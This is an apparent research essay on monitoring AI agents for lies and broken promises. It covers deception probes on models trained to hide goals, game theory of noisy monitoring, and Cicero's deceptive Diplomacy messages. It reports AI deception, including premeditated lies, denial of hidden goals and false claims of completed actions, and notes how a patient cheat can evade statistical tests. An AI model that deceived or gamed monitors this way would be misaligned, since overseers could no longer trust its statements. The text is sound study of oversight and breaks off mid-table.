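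Models that have learned to lie in training are harder to catch than models that lie on instruction. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only answers whose written reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. A standard probe scored 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.52 on these models. A probe that reads the activations while the model answers the question "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because answers without clear signs of the belief in their reasoning had been removed.

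*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most encouraging result. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 varied sources. Their strongest probe is a small neural network that reads several layers and many tokens at once. They tested it on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though one did have it. The probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials, even though the text did not help to tell them apart. It detects only statements the model believes are false, so it could miss statements that are true but misleading.

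A detector with a high AUROC can also perform poorly when false alarms must be rare. In November 2026, Al Zami and colleagues reported that one probe on Llama 3.3 70B ranked false denials of hazardous knowledge well above honest answers. But when the threshold was set so that only 1% of answers to ordinary requests exceeded it, the probe flagged none of the false denials. They also compared six detectors at a false positive rate of 1%, and none caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. Most of these detectors are much simpler than the probe in *Telling FIBS*, which may explain part of the gap in performance.

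### When is a model really lying?

All these figures depend on correctly labeled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often cannot label examples with confidence, because labeling one as deceptive implies a claim about what the model believes and wants.

A model may say something false as a reflex. If developers train it to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it may have learned to respond to the name without aiming to mislead her. It may also be acting out a story. In one honesty test, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility and must tell the president whether it has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini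 that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get the model to admit that it wasn't, and they suspect that it was no longer lying.

Labels can also be wrong because the official answer to a question is wrong. When Cooney and colleagues had a model check the multiple-choice questions behind one of the *Liars' Bench* tests, it flagged 20% as having an incorrect official answer. A model that picks a different answer to one of these questions may be right.

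*Telling FIBS* avoids the problem by looking only for statements that the model believes false, whatever its motive, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may be easier to study than chatbots, because their actions can contradict what they say. Policing promises has the same advantage, provided that somebody can see the actions.

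### Why most accusations can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false accusations if lies are rare. Suppose that 5% of statements are deceptive, about the rate in Peskov's Diplomacy games, and that a detector flags 90% of deceptive statements (*t* = 0.9) and 10% of honest ones (*f* = 0.1). Of 1,000 statements, it would flag 45 of the 50 deceptive ones and 95 of the 950 honest ones. Only 45 of the 140 flagged statements, or about 32%, would be deceptive.

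The same calculation can be done with odds. Before any check, the odds that a statement is deceptive are 50 to 950, or about 0.053. A flag multiplies these odds by *t*/*f*, which is 9 here, raising them to 0.47, a probability of 32%. How reliable an accusation is therefore depends on the ratio of the two rates, and the sanction needed for deterrence depends on their difference. The next table shows both results for the detectors above, assuming a gain of 2 from lying and a deception rate of 5%.

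| Monitor | *t* | *f* | Smallest sanction that deters | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without aids (Bond and DePaulo) | 0.47 | 0.39 | 25 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Diplomacy (Wongkamjan and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 19 | 6% |
| CTRL-D on Diplomacy (Wongkamjan and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.001 | 8.5 | 92% |
| Best of six detectors at a 1% rate (Al Zami and colleagues) | 0.47 | 0.01 | 4.3 | 71% |
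| Strongest probe, hidden-goal test (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.03 | 2.2 | 62% |

The monitors were tested on different lies, so these results can't be used to rank them, and CTRL-D's false positive rate is based on a single false positive. CTRL-D misses most lies, but its flags are usually right. The strongest probe catches nearly all lies, but more than a third of its flags would be wrong. The table's figures also depend on agents continuing to lie as they did in the tests, when none of them had trained against the detector.

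A second check can reduce wrongful sanctions. If a sanction requires flags from two detectors with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 whose mistakes are independent, about 81% of the sanctioned statements are deceptive. Two probes that both classify obedience as honesty would often fail on the same statements, so their mistakes would not be independent.

Successful deterrence lowers the share of accusations that are correct. If sanctions reduce the share of deceptive statements from 5% to 1%, the original detector flags 9 lies and 99 honest statements in every 1,000 statements, so only about 8% of its accusations are correct.

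## What happens to cooperation when the monitor makes mistakes?

The Sanctioning Agents in Diplomacy could punish a single breach for the rest of the game without endangering honest partners, because every move was visible. If a monitor had wrongly flagged 5% of kept promises, an honest partner would have had a 36% chance of avoiding a false accusation over 20 turns.

Economists call monitoring imperfect when the parties see only noisy signals of what others did. Monitoring is public if everyone sees the same signal, and private if each party sees its own. In a long relationship, the usual sanction is to stop cooperating. This also hurts the party that imposes it, so a false alarm harms both sides.

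### Price wars without a cheat

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models this problem with a cartel. Several firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. No firm can observe how much the others produce, but they all see the market price, which drops when a firm overproduces and also when demand is weak.

The firms agree on a trigger price and all restrict their output as long as the market price stays above it. When the price falls below it, every firm switches to the output that maximizes its own profit given what the others produce. This price war lasts for a fixed time, and then the firms restrict their output again.

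Suppose restrained output brings an average price of 100 and the trigger price is 80. If every firm keeps to the agreement, a price war starts only if weak demand pushes the price more than 20% below average. If one firm's extra output lowers the average price to 90, a drop of just over 11% from that new average is enough. Overproducing raises a firm's profit now but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the immediate gain from a little extra output equals the expected loss of future profit.

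Overproducing doesn't pay, so no firm does it. Each firm can work this out about the others, so when the price falls below the trigger, they all know that weak demand caused it. They start the price war anyway, because a firm that expects the others to raise their output does best to raise its own. They would all earn more if they waived the punishment that time. But if firms expected such waivers, overproducing would no longer risk a price war, and each of them would overproduce.

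Green and Porter give the example of an industry with weekly prices where a price war has a 2.5% chance of starting in any normal week and lasts ten weeks. Price wars then happen about once a year and take up a fifth of the time. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for a cartel of American railroads in the 1880s.

The railroad evidence doesn't fully support the model, however. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, describe a later analysis in which Ellison found signs of secret price cutting, which should not occur if the threat works. Ellison also estimated that the price wars were too weak a threat to deter it. Parties that can talk to each other also might not go through with a punishment that hurts them all. Barton (2026), in *(Ab)using Indifference*, points out that no symmetric scheme of this kind is renegotiation-proof when the signal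 is anonymous, meaning that it doesn't show who cheated.

### How accurate does the monitor have to be?

The one-period condition for deterrence was *g* ≤ (*t* − *f*)*S*, where *g* is the gain from a breach and *S* is the sanction. In a repeated relationship, *S* is the value of the future cooperation that a flag destroys, and that value depends on the monitor's mistakes.

Suppose that each party earns *u* in every period of cooperation. A payoff in the next period is worth *d* times as much as the same payoff now, either because the parties are impatient or because the relationship may end. A flag ends cooperation for good, and both parties then earn 0. If nobody cheats, a false alarm occurs with probability *f* in each period, so the value of the relationship, *V*, is this period's payoff plus the discounted value of continuing:

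*V* = *u* + *d*(1 − *f*)*V*, which gives *V* = *u* / (1 − *d*(1 − *f*)).

A party that cheats once earns *u* + *g* now, and the relationship survives with probability 1 − *t*. Cheating does not pay if

*u* + *d*(1 − *f*)*V* ≥ *u* + *g* + *d*(1 − *t*)*V*, or *g* ≤ *d*(*t* − *f*)*V*.

The table shows the results for *u* = 1 and *d* = 0.9. With a gain of 1 from cheating, cooperation is stable if the last column is at least 1.

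| Monitor | *t* | *f* | Value of the relationship, *V* | Largest gain it deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Fairly accurate | 0.8 | 0.05 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Misses more breaches | 0.55 | 0.05 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Accuses more innocent parties | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Does both | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

The parties can sustain cooperation with the fairly accurate monitor, but false alarms eliminate almost a third of the relationship's potential value. Cooperation is not possible with the monitor in the last row.

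In a one-off deal with a fixed sanction, missed breaches and false accusations weaken deterrence equally, because only the difference between *t* and *f* matters. In an ongoing relationship, false accusations do more damage. The monitors in the third and fourth rows have the same difference, 0.5, but the one that accuses more innocent parties deters a gain of only 1.2, compared with 3.1 for the other. Its false alarms lead both sides to expect a short relationship, so they have less to lose by breaking their commitments.

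### Leniency and forgiveness

Ending cooperation forever after a single flag is harsher than necessary. With the fairly accurate monitor, this punishment deters breaches that would gain up to 4.7, but the actual gain is only 1. A lenient strategy lets some apparent breaches pass, and a forgiving one returns to cooperation after a period of punishment. Either can reduce the losses from false alarms.

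Alexander Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5–6*, analyzes a lenient version in which a random draw that both parties can see determines whether they end cooperation after a bad signal or carry on. With the fairly accurate monitor, they need to end cooperation after only about 16% of bad signals to deter cheating that gains 1. The value of the relationship then rises from 6.9 to 9.3. If they ended it after only 10% of bad signals, a party would gain by cheating. Suspending cooperation for a limited time can have the same effect as a small chance of ending it forever.

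Such leniency differs from the waivers that would destroy Green and Porter's cartel because the parties fix the chance of punishment in advance, regardless of whether they later believe the accused. If punishment depended on that belief, they would never punish anyone, since in equilibrium they would always believe that the accused is innocent.

Even the best rule of this kind leaves a loss. Cooperation is worth at most

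*u* − *fg* / (*t* − *f*)

per period, which is 0.93 in the example. The amount subtracted is the same as the expected loss to honest agents from the smallest deterrent sanction in a one-off deal. It doesn't depend on *d*. More patient parties can punish less often, but they also lose more each time cooperation breaks down, and the two effects cancel out.

If the loss is larger than *u*, no amount of patience makes cooperation possible. Rearranging the expression shows that cooperation requires *t*/*f* to exceed 1 + *g*/*u*. When the gain from cheating equals the gain from cooperating, a breach must be more than twice as likely as honest conduct to raise a flag. The monitor with *t* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.3 has a ratio of only 1.67, so in this case neither leniency nor patience can sustain cooperation when both parties share the punishment.

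### Students in a noisy prisoner's dilemma

Aoyagi and Fréchette tested how noise affects cooperation in an experiment with 240 participants at Ohio State University. In each round, two players chose between cooperating and defecting. They earned 25 points each if both cooperated and 16 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 28 and the cooperator 15. After each round, the match continued with probability 0.9.

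The players did not see each other's choices. They both saw a number that averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected. A computer added random noise to this number, and the amount of noise varied between groups. In one of two comparison games, the players received no signal. In the other, they saw their opponent's choices but met a new opponent every round.

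Relative to the 16 points for mutual defection, *u* is 9 and *g* is 3, so cooperation requires *t*/*f* to exceed 1 + 3/9, or about 1.33. If players punish when the number falls below a threshold of 18 or lower, the ratio depends only on the noise. In the table, a payoff of 0 means constant mutual defection and 1 means constant mutual cooperation.

| Typical size of the noise (standard deviation) | *t*/*f* | Best symmetric equilibrium payoff | Observed payoff |
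|---|---|---|---|
| None | no false alarms | 1 | 0.845 |
| 1.4 | 7.4 | 0.948 | 0.774 |
| 5.7 | 1.65 | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| 14.1 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.467 |
| No signal | 1 | 0 | 0.270 |
| New opponent every round | no false alarms | 0 | 0.418 |

Payoffs fell with more noise, as the theory predicts. Also as predicted, players' payoffs rose from match to match as they gained experience in the three games where theory allows cooperation, and fell in the others. With the noisiest signal, players did about as well as those who met a new opponent every round, so a lasting relationship gave them little or no detectable advantage.

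The effect was smaller than predicted. Players cooperated less than they could have when the signal was good, and more than self-interest can explain when it was poor. Some would probably have cooperated without any threat of punishment, since even players who met a new opponent every round had a cooperation rate of 0.418.

Few players seem to have punished forever. In most of the games, the strategy that best fitted their choices was to cooperate if the latest signal was above some threshold and defect otherwise. This strategy is forgiving, because one good signal restores cooperation, but not especially lenient, because one bad signal can end it. Players with the second-noisiest signal used a more complicated strategy that also depended on their own previous choice.

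The players made no promises in this game, and they knew exactly how noisy the signal was. Parties that don't know their monitor's error rates would find it harder to choose a sensible threshold.

### Knowing whom to blame

Price wars and broken-off relationships punish every party, including the victim of a breach. If the signal shows which party probably cheated, that party can compensate the other, and the punishment no longer destroys value.

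In Wolitzky's example, there is a separate noisy signal about each party. A party with a bad signal pays the other *g*/(*t* − *f*), and cooperation ends only if it refuses. With *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, the payment is 1.33. Cheating raises the chance of having to pay by 0.75, so the average extra payment is 1, which cancels out the gain from cheating. Honest parties sometimes pay because of a false signal, but they receive such payments equally often, and the relationship keeps its full value of 10.

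Payments can make even the monitor with *t* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.3 good enough to sustain cooperation. The payment rises to 5, but a party that refuses to pay loses future cooperation worth 9, so it pays. An honest party that is wrongly accused must then be able to afford a payment of five times its income from one period. The arrangement also works only if everyone can see without error whether the money arrived.

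*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) generalizes the idea by proving that noisy public signals need not prevent cooperation if the parties are patient enough. Under certain conditions, any feasible set of payoffs that gives each party at least what it could secure on its own can arise in equilibrium. Results of this type are called folk theorems.

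The theorem's central condition is that a deviation by one party must produce a different pattern of signals from a deviation by another. Separate signals about each party meet this condition even if they are noisy, but a market price that depends only on total output does not, because it falls equally whichever firm overproduces. When the signals differ only slightly, the parties may have to be extremely patient. The theorem also shows only that good outcomes are possible, not that the parties will reach them, since permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

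Telling parties apart matters more as a group grows. Suppose the monitor with *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05 watches every member separately, but any flag ends cooperation for all. With *u* = 1, *g* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, cooperation is stable between two parties. Among 20 honest members, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% each period. A single cheat raises the chance of a flag only to 92%, and the largest gain from cheating that the threat can deter drops to about 0.4.

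Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Repeated Games with Many Players*. If every member's conduct is subject to some independent noise, collective punishment can sustain cooperation only if the members' patience grows exponentially with the size of the group. Cooperation requires far less patience when members are monitored individually, and random audits of individual members are close to the best use of limited information. They point to the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members. It checks each producer's sales and can fine a violator or impound its syrup instead of starting a price war.

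### When each side sees something different

With a public signal, both sides at least know when punishment is due. Two negotiators who each run their own lie detector lack this common knowledge. One may mistakenly detect a breach while the other, having kept its word, is unaware of any problem.

Bhaskar and van Damme's (1997) *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring* illustrates the difficulty with two traders, one sending lychees and the other mangoes. Good fruit costs more to supply, and it occasionally spoils on the way. Each trader sees only the fruit they receive. They have two chances to trade. In the second round, both will send cheap fruit, which is still better for them than not trading, but each wants to trade only if the other does.

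The traders might try to enforce quality in the first round by threatening to cancel the second. This would work if both could see all the fruit that arrived. After a bad delivery, each would cancel because they expected the other to. The only drawback is that they would sometimes cancel over fruit that had spoiled by accident.

With private signals, the plan fails. Suppose 1% of good fruit spoils and a trader who sent good mangoes receives bad lychees. If she believes her partner is following the plan, she must conclude that the lychees spoiled on the way. She also knows her mangoes had a 99% chance of arriving in good condition, so her partner almost certainly intends to trade again. She does better to ignore the bad lychees and trade. Her partner can foresee this, so he has no reason to send good lychees.

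The argument holds even if the spoilage rate falls from 1% to one in a million, because the trader still attributes any bad fruit to an accident. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 8*, emphasizes how abruptly noise changes the outcome. With perfect monitoring, a two-round game like this one has an equilibrium in which the parties cooperate in the first round and each party's course of action is strictly best. If the two signals are independent, even a tiny amount of noise means that both parties defect in the first round of every equilibrium where each party's course of action is strictly best. Cooperation can survive if the signals are almost perfectly correlated, because a trader who sees a problem can be fairly sure that her partner sees it too.

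Communication can restore cooperation in an indefinitely repeated relationship by making private observations public. Complaining doesn't help in the two-round fruit trade, though. A complaint would cancel the second trade, which the complainer still wants, so she keeps quiet.

Another solution is for the traders to cheat occasionally. Bad fruit is then evidence of cheating, and a trader who receives it has a reason to respond. But this gives up some cooperation to protect the rest. Bhaskar and van Damme show that in their game the loss can remain substantial even when spoilage is extremely rare, unless the traders can also coordinate their actions using a random event they both observe.

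Game theorists have also constructed strategies that make each party's beliefs irrelevant. After a bad signal, a player switches to punishment with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Take a relationship worth 10, a gain of 1 from cheating, *d* = 0.9 and almost no noise. Punishing about 11% of apparent breaches makes the other player indifferent, because cheating then lowers the cheater's expected future payoff by 0.9 × 0.11 × 10, or about 1. A player who is always indifferent is willing to follow the prescribed response whatever the other side has seen. Wolitzky notes that researchers have used extensions of this approach to prove folk theorems for very general kinds of private monitoring.

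These strategies are fragile, because an indifferent player has no reason to base its choice on the signal. Barton proves that under fairly weak assumptions they stop working when players have slightly different preferences that others cannot observe. A player with a small private taste for cooperating will always cooperate, even after a bad signal, and one with a small taste for defecting will always defect. The result applies when the players' private signals are independent and don't affect their own payoffs. If a bad signal helps predict what the other side will do next, the player again has a reason to respond to it.

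### Waiting for more evidence

A single observation may be too weak to justify punishment, particularly if the monitor checks often. Suppose a monitor reports breaches, and a report arrives on 1% of days when a supplier is honest and 5% of days when it cheats. The ratio *t*/*f* is 5. Now suppose the monitor instead reports proof of good service, which arrives on 5% of honest days and 1% of dishonest ones. Punishing the supplier for a day without proof would punish it on 95% of honest days and 99% of dishonest ones, a ratio of only 1.04. Wolitzky shows that shared punishments cannot sustain any cooperation when a monitor reports only good news and reviews become frequent enough.

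Longer review periods make it easier to tell cheating suppliers from honest ones. Over 60 days, an honest supplier has a 5% chance of showing no proof of good service, while a cheating one has a 55% chance, so the ratio rises to about 12. But a cheat can keep its gains for up to 60 days before anyone responds.

In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) consider players who agree to choose their actions at random with certain probabilities. Everyone sees the actions but not the probabilities behind them. The players cooperate until a statistical test finds enough evidence that somebody is using different probabilities, and then they punish permanently. Capitaine and colleagues compare this with how sports authorities track an athlete's blood values over the years and impose sanctions when the record becomes too unlikely for a clean athlete.

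One of their two methods updates the evidence after every round. In a simplified example, two firms agree that each will take a profitable order half the time, at random, and otherwise leave it to a third party. Each firm's score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.4 when the firm takes the order and by 0.6 when it doesn't. The firms punish when a score reaches 20. An honest firm's average multiplier is 1, so by Ville's inequality its chance of ever being punished is at most 5%, however long the relationship lasts. A firm that takes 70% of the orders from the start will typically reach 20 after about 36 rounds.

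This protection for honest firms also helps a patient cheat. After 100 honest rounds, a firm's score is typically about 0.00016. If the firm then starts taking 70% of the orders, its score will take about 142 rounds to reach 20, four times as many as before. The Learned Deviator in Diplomacy, which kept its contracts for about 80 turns before breaking one, would benefit from such a test. Capitaine and colleagues prove that their continuous test deters players who deviate in the same way throughout, but the proof does not cover players who change their behavior over time.

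Their other method divides the game into blocks of equal length and tests each block separately, so a good record in earlier blocks can't offset cheating in the current one. This version deters every kind of deviation, and the threat of punishment remains credible at every point in the game. But each block adds a new risk of a false alarm, and the method doesn't limit the overall risk. If the chance were 1% per block, an honest player would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 blocks.

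The choice between the two methods depends on whether the parties worry more about punishing an honest partner or about facing one that adapts to the test.

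## Can a changed plan be told apart from bad faith?

A statistical test can show that a firm has been taking more than its share of orders, but not why. The firm may be cheating, or its manager may have misread the agreement. The reason matters because a penalty can only deter people who had a choice. But the reason can be hard to find out, even when everybody can see that someone broke a promise.

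Suppose a supplier promises to deliver 100 crates of fruit on Friday and nothing arrives. At least five causes are possible.

| Cause | What happened | Bad faith? | What a penalty can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intention to perform | The supplier took the deposit and never planned to deliver | yes | Makes empty promises unprofitable |
| Change of mind for gain | It planned to deliver, then sold the crates to a higher bidder | yes | Makes the higher bid less attractive |
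| Changed circumstances | A flood closed the only road on Thursday | no | Encourages it to prepare for floods or promise less |
| Inability | It never had 100 crates, but thought it did | no | Encourages it to count its stock before promising |
| Misunderstanding | It thought the buyer meant the following Friday | no | Encourages clearer wording |

A supplier that knows it has no crates belongs in the first row, since it cannot intend to deliver them. A change of mind is harder to distinguish from changed circumstances. If the flood leaves open a longer route that costs $300 more, delivery is still possible but less profitable. Whether the flood excuses the supplier depends on what the parties agreed, or on what a court thinks they would have agreed.

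### Why the breach rate is not enough

Let *s* be the share of deals in which a shock, such as a flood, prevents delivery, and let *c* be the share of the remaining deals in which the supplier cheats. The share of promises it breaks is then

*b* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*.

A supplier that breaches 20% of its deals may be honest and suffer shocks in 20% of them. It may also suffer shocks in 10% of its deals and cheat in about 11% of the rest, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 ≈ 0.2. If there were no shocks, it would have to be cheating in 20% of its deals.

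More observations of the same kind don't help. After 10,000 deals the buyer knows *b* almost exactly, but the equation still has two unknowns. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well no matter how much data there is.

The effect of a penalty depends on which explanation is true. A penalty large enough to stop all cheating would cut the dishonest supplier's breach rate from 20% to 10%. The honest supplier's rate would stay at 20%, and it would pay the penalty in one deal out of five without ever having cheated.

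The buyer needs other evidence to tell the two suppliers apart, ideally independent evidence of the shocks. Suppose that every real shock leaves a trace, such as a police notice about a closed road, and that the buyer investigates five broken promises chosen at random. The honest supplier can point to a shock in all five cases. The dishonest one suffered a shock in only half of its breaches, so its chance of passing all five checks is one in 32.

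The buyer can also check whether a supplier breaks more promises when it stands to gain from doing so. Suppose a rival customer offers a higher price in half of the deals, and the dishonest supplier cheats only then. It will break 30% of its promises in those deals and 10% in the others, while the honest supplier breaks 20% in both. This comparison can mislead if the shocks also make breaches profitable. A frost that destroys part of the harvest raises the price of the rest, so honest suppliers may fail most often when other customers are paying more.

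Timing is a similar clue. The timing of a flood doesn't depend on whether the buyer has paid, but a cheat has good reason to wait for the payment. The Learned Deviator in Diplomacy kept its contracts until its partners were too weak to retaliate, a pattern that accidents would rarely produce.

An honest supplier that hears about the flood on Thursday will usually call at once so that the buyer can find fruit elsewhere. A cheat that calls early may lose the payment, so a prompt warning is evidence of good faith. But a cheat can imitate it by calling just after the money arrives. Silence is weaker evidence of bad faith when the supplier is a language model, because these models often depart from an announced plan with no mention of the change, even in their reasoning.

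### How Cicero's messages relate to its plans

Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing program, is a useful test case because its design is public and researchers have examined its games in detail. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explain how they tried to make its messages match its plans.

A planning module predicts what the other players will do in the current turn and chooses Cicero's best moves. It also chooses moves to seek from Cicero's conversation partner, from among those the partner is likely to accept. The designers call the combined moves an intent. A language model then writes a message that fits the intent. For example, if Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria with its partner's help, the message might ask for that help.

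To train the language model, the designers needed human messages labeled with the moves they referred to. Players' final orders would have made poor labels, because people lie or change their plans after writing. The designers instead trained another model to predict moves from conversations, only on cases where a lie detector classified the player as truthful. This model labeled each message as if the conversation had ended there. On a small test set, 97% of its labels matched the message, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

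Experts reviewed messages from 126 game situations and found that about 93% were consistent with Cicero's plan. A filter then removed messages that seemed to contradict the plan, though in a separate test it caught only 65% of the messages it should have removed.

However, Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version. A promise that matched the plan when Cicero made it can be out of date a minute later. Another filter blocks messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, such as one that reveals an attack to its target. Cicero can therefore mislead a player by omission even if everything it writes is true.

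Earlier promises have only a weak influence on the final decision. Cicero chooses the moves *a* that maximize

*u*(*a*) + 0.003 × ln *τ*(*a*),

where *u* is its expected score and *τ* is the estimated probability that a human player would make those moves after the same conversation. Suppose this probability is 80% for the promised moves and 1% for a betrayal. The second term then favors the promise by 0.003 × ln 80, or about 0.013. If scores run from 0 to 1, Cicero will break the promise for any gain above 1.3 percentage points. In effect, this term is a very small sanction.

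Promises about later turns have even less to do with Cicero's planning, which covers only the current turn. The intent for later turns comes from a model that imitates human players. If Cicero promises to leave England alone next year, the promise reflects what people tend to do in such positions, without any calculation of whether Cicero's planning will later favor keeping it.

Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful", but acknowledged that it occasionally contradicted its plans. One of the designers went further and said that Cicero would never intentionally backstab its allies.

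### The charge of premeditated deception

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute both claims. They point out that to commit honestly, a speaker must be sincere when making the commitment and must then uphold it. They found failures of both kinds in transcripts of Cicero's games.

In Park and colleagues' main example, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it approached England only after making the plan with Germany.

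They also describe broken promises that may have been honest at first. Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, but soon proposed that Germany join it in attacking England. In another game, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.

In the North Sea case, the order of the messages is strong evidence against an ordinary change of mind, but it doesn't show what Cicero planned for its own fleets when it wrote to England. An intent is a list of moves, so it can't represent a conditional promise to defend England if somebody invades. The language model may have added that promise because human players often write such things. England would have been misled either way, but the message was a lie only if Cicero's plan already conflicted with it.

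Park and colleagues do not need to settle this point. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they say explicitly that an AI system need not have beliefs or goals to meet the definition. This definition suits risk assessment, since a player who loses territory because of a misleading message suffers the same loss whatever produced the message. It is less suitable for deciding on a sanction that depends on bad faith.

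Their simplest example doesn't involve a plan. Cicero went offline for ten minutes because of a technical fault, and when another player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Anyone who knows that Cicero is a program can tell that this is false. This answer too may imitate how people explain an absence.

### What the records can prove

A few striking examples show that Cicero misled people, but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues used their program for checking promises against final orders to measure the frequency in 24 games, in which two to four humans played alongside copies of Cicero:

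| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to humans | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to other copies of Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| Humans to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Humans to humans | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this measure, Cicero was more reliable than the people it played against. But the program that flagged breaches made many mistakes. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the breaches it flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. If these rates apply equally to everyone, the 53 flagged breaches by Cicero toward humans correspond to about 53 × 0.51 / 0.71, or 38, real ones. However, Cicero and humans write differently, so the program may have misclassified Cicero's messages more or less often than theirs. It also counts breaches per message rather than per promise.

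These figures don't contradict the examples from Park and colleagues. The program looks for specific moves and cannot detect a false offer of alliance. In one game, a human playing Italy told Cicero that an alliance sounded good and then deceived it. The program found nothing. The program could easily have missed the promise to defend England too.

To measure lies, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked the human players to label their own messages. The players marked 273 messages to Cicero as lies, about 5% of what they sent it, and 45 messages to other humans, about 2% of what they sent each other. Cicero gave no such labels, so the study can compare how often humans and Cicero broke commitments, but not how often they lied. Humans suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of those from other humans, but these suspicions are a poor substitute for labels because humans recognized only five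 of the 45 lies that other humans told them.

The available records answer different questions:

| Record | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and final orders | A player did not make a promised move | Why the player did not make it |
| Full transcript of the negotiations | A player made conflicting promises, and in which order | What the player planned at the time |
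| The sender's own labels | Which statements the sender admits were lies | Lies the sender does not admit |
| Log of the plan behind each message | Whether a statement matched the plan when the player sent it | Whether anything excused a later change |

A human player's plans cannot be logged, but Cicero's were, and Wongkamjan and colleagues used those logged intents to study persuasion. Researchers could compare the same logs with the 53 suspected breaches to tell which promises were false from the start and which Cicero later dropped.

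Even a complete log would not be enough to tell a changed plan from bad faith in every case. Cicero changes its plan when a new message or prediction makes another move look better, so the change is both a response to circumstances and a pursuit of gain. Whether the change is bad faith depends on which new circumstances the players accept as an excuse.

### Promises that are impossible from the start

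Inability is easier to establish, at least when the speaker is a program with a known set of tools. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) studies promises such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that can't act until the user writes again. The paper calls a promise of later action empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry it out.

The researchers gave models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services, and varied which tools the models had. In the simplest setup, the models had no tools and no information about what they could do after replying. Four small open-weight models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, made an empty promise in 37.2% of their responses and falsely claimed to have already done something in another 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4%.

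A checker produced these figures in two steps. First, a language model listed the promises in each reply without knowing which tools were available. Then fixed rules compared each promise with the tools, and a language model decided only the unclear cases. Human reviewers found the checker too strict with some replies. Even if all of its likely false alarms count as acceptable, the failure rate for the small models is at least 31.5%.

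GPT-6.1 Sol's result is less certain because the same model also served as the judge. Failure rates also depended on where the requests came from. The researchers wrote about half of them from templates, and the small models failed on these 51.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for requests taken from a collection of voice-assistant commands.

Many of the failures seem to come from ignorance rather than bad faith. When the researchers told the small models that they could not act between messages, the failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0%. But a quarter of the responses still failed, so ignorance is not the whole explanation.

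Models also made promises they could have kept but did nothing to carry out. When they had a scheduling tool, they failed to use it for 7.6% of the promises that required it, not counting replies that mainly asked the user for details. Describing the software's limits did not help. Strict instructions to use the tool or decline the request lowered the overall failure rate by only 4.4 percentage points and made the models refuse more requests they could have fulfilled. Running the checker on each finished reply and having the model rewrite the faulty ones worked better. This lowered failures by 12.5 points with few extra refusals, but the rewrite only removed the promise and did not schedule the reminder.

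This kind of check can catch an empty promise when the agent makes it, while most methods for detecting broken promises have to wait for the promised action. A monitor can block the promise before anyone relies on it, without knowing what the agent intended. A similar check could stop a purchasing agent from promising $10,000 when its budget is $8,000, but it can't show whether an agent that has the money will pay.

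### How people respond when they can see intentions

If the parties could observe each other's intentions, they could punish bad faith and forgive accidents. *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015) tested how people use such information in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player could give up 2 points to give the other player 3, or 8 in a more generous version. A computer reversed one choice in eight at random. Some players saw only the result, while others also saw what their partner had chosen.

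| Benefit to the partner | Cooperation with hidden intentions | Cooperation with visible intentions | Cooperation without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 32% | 60% | 49% |
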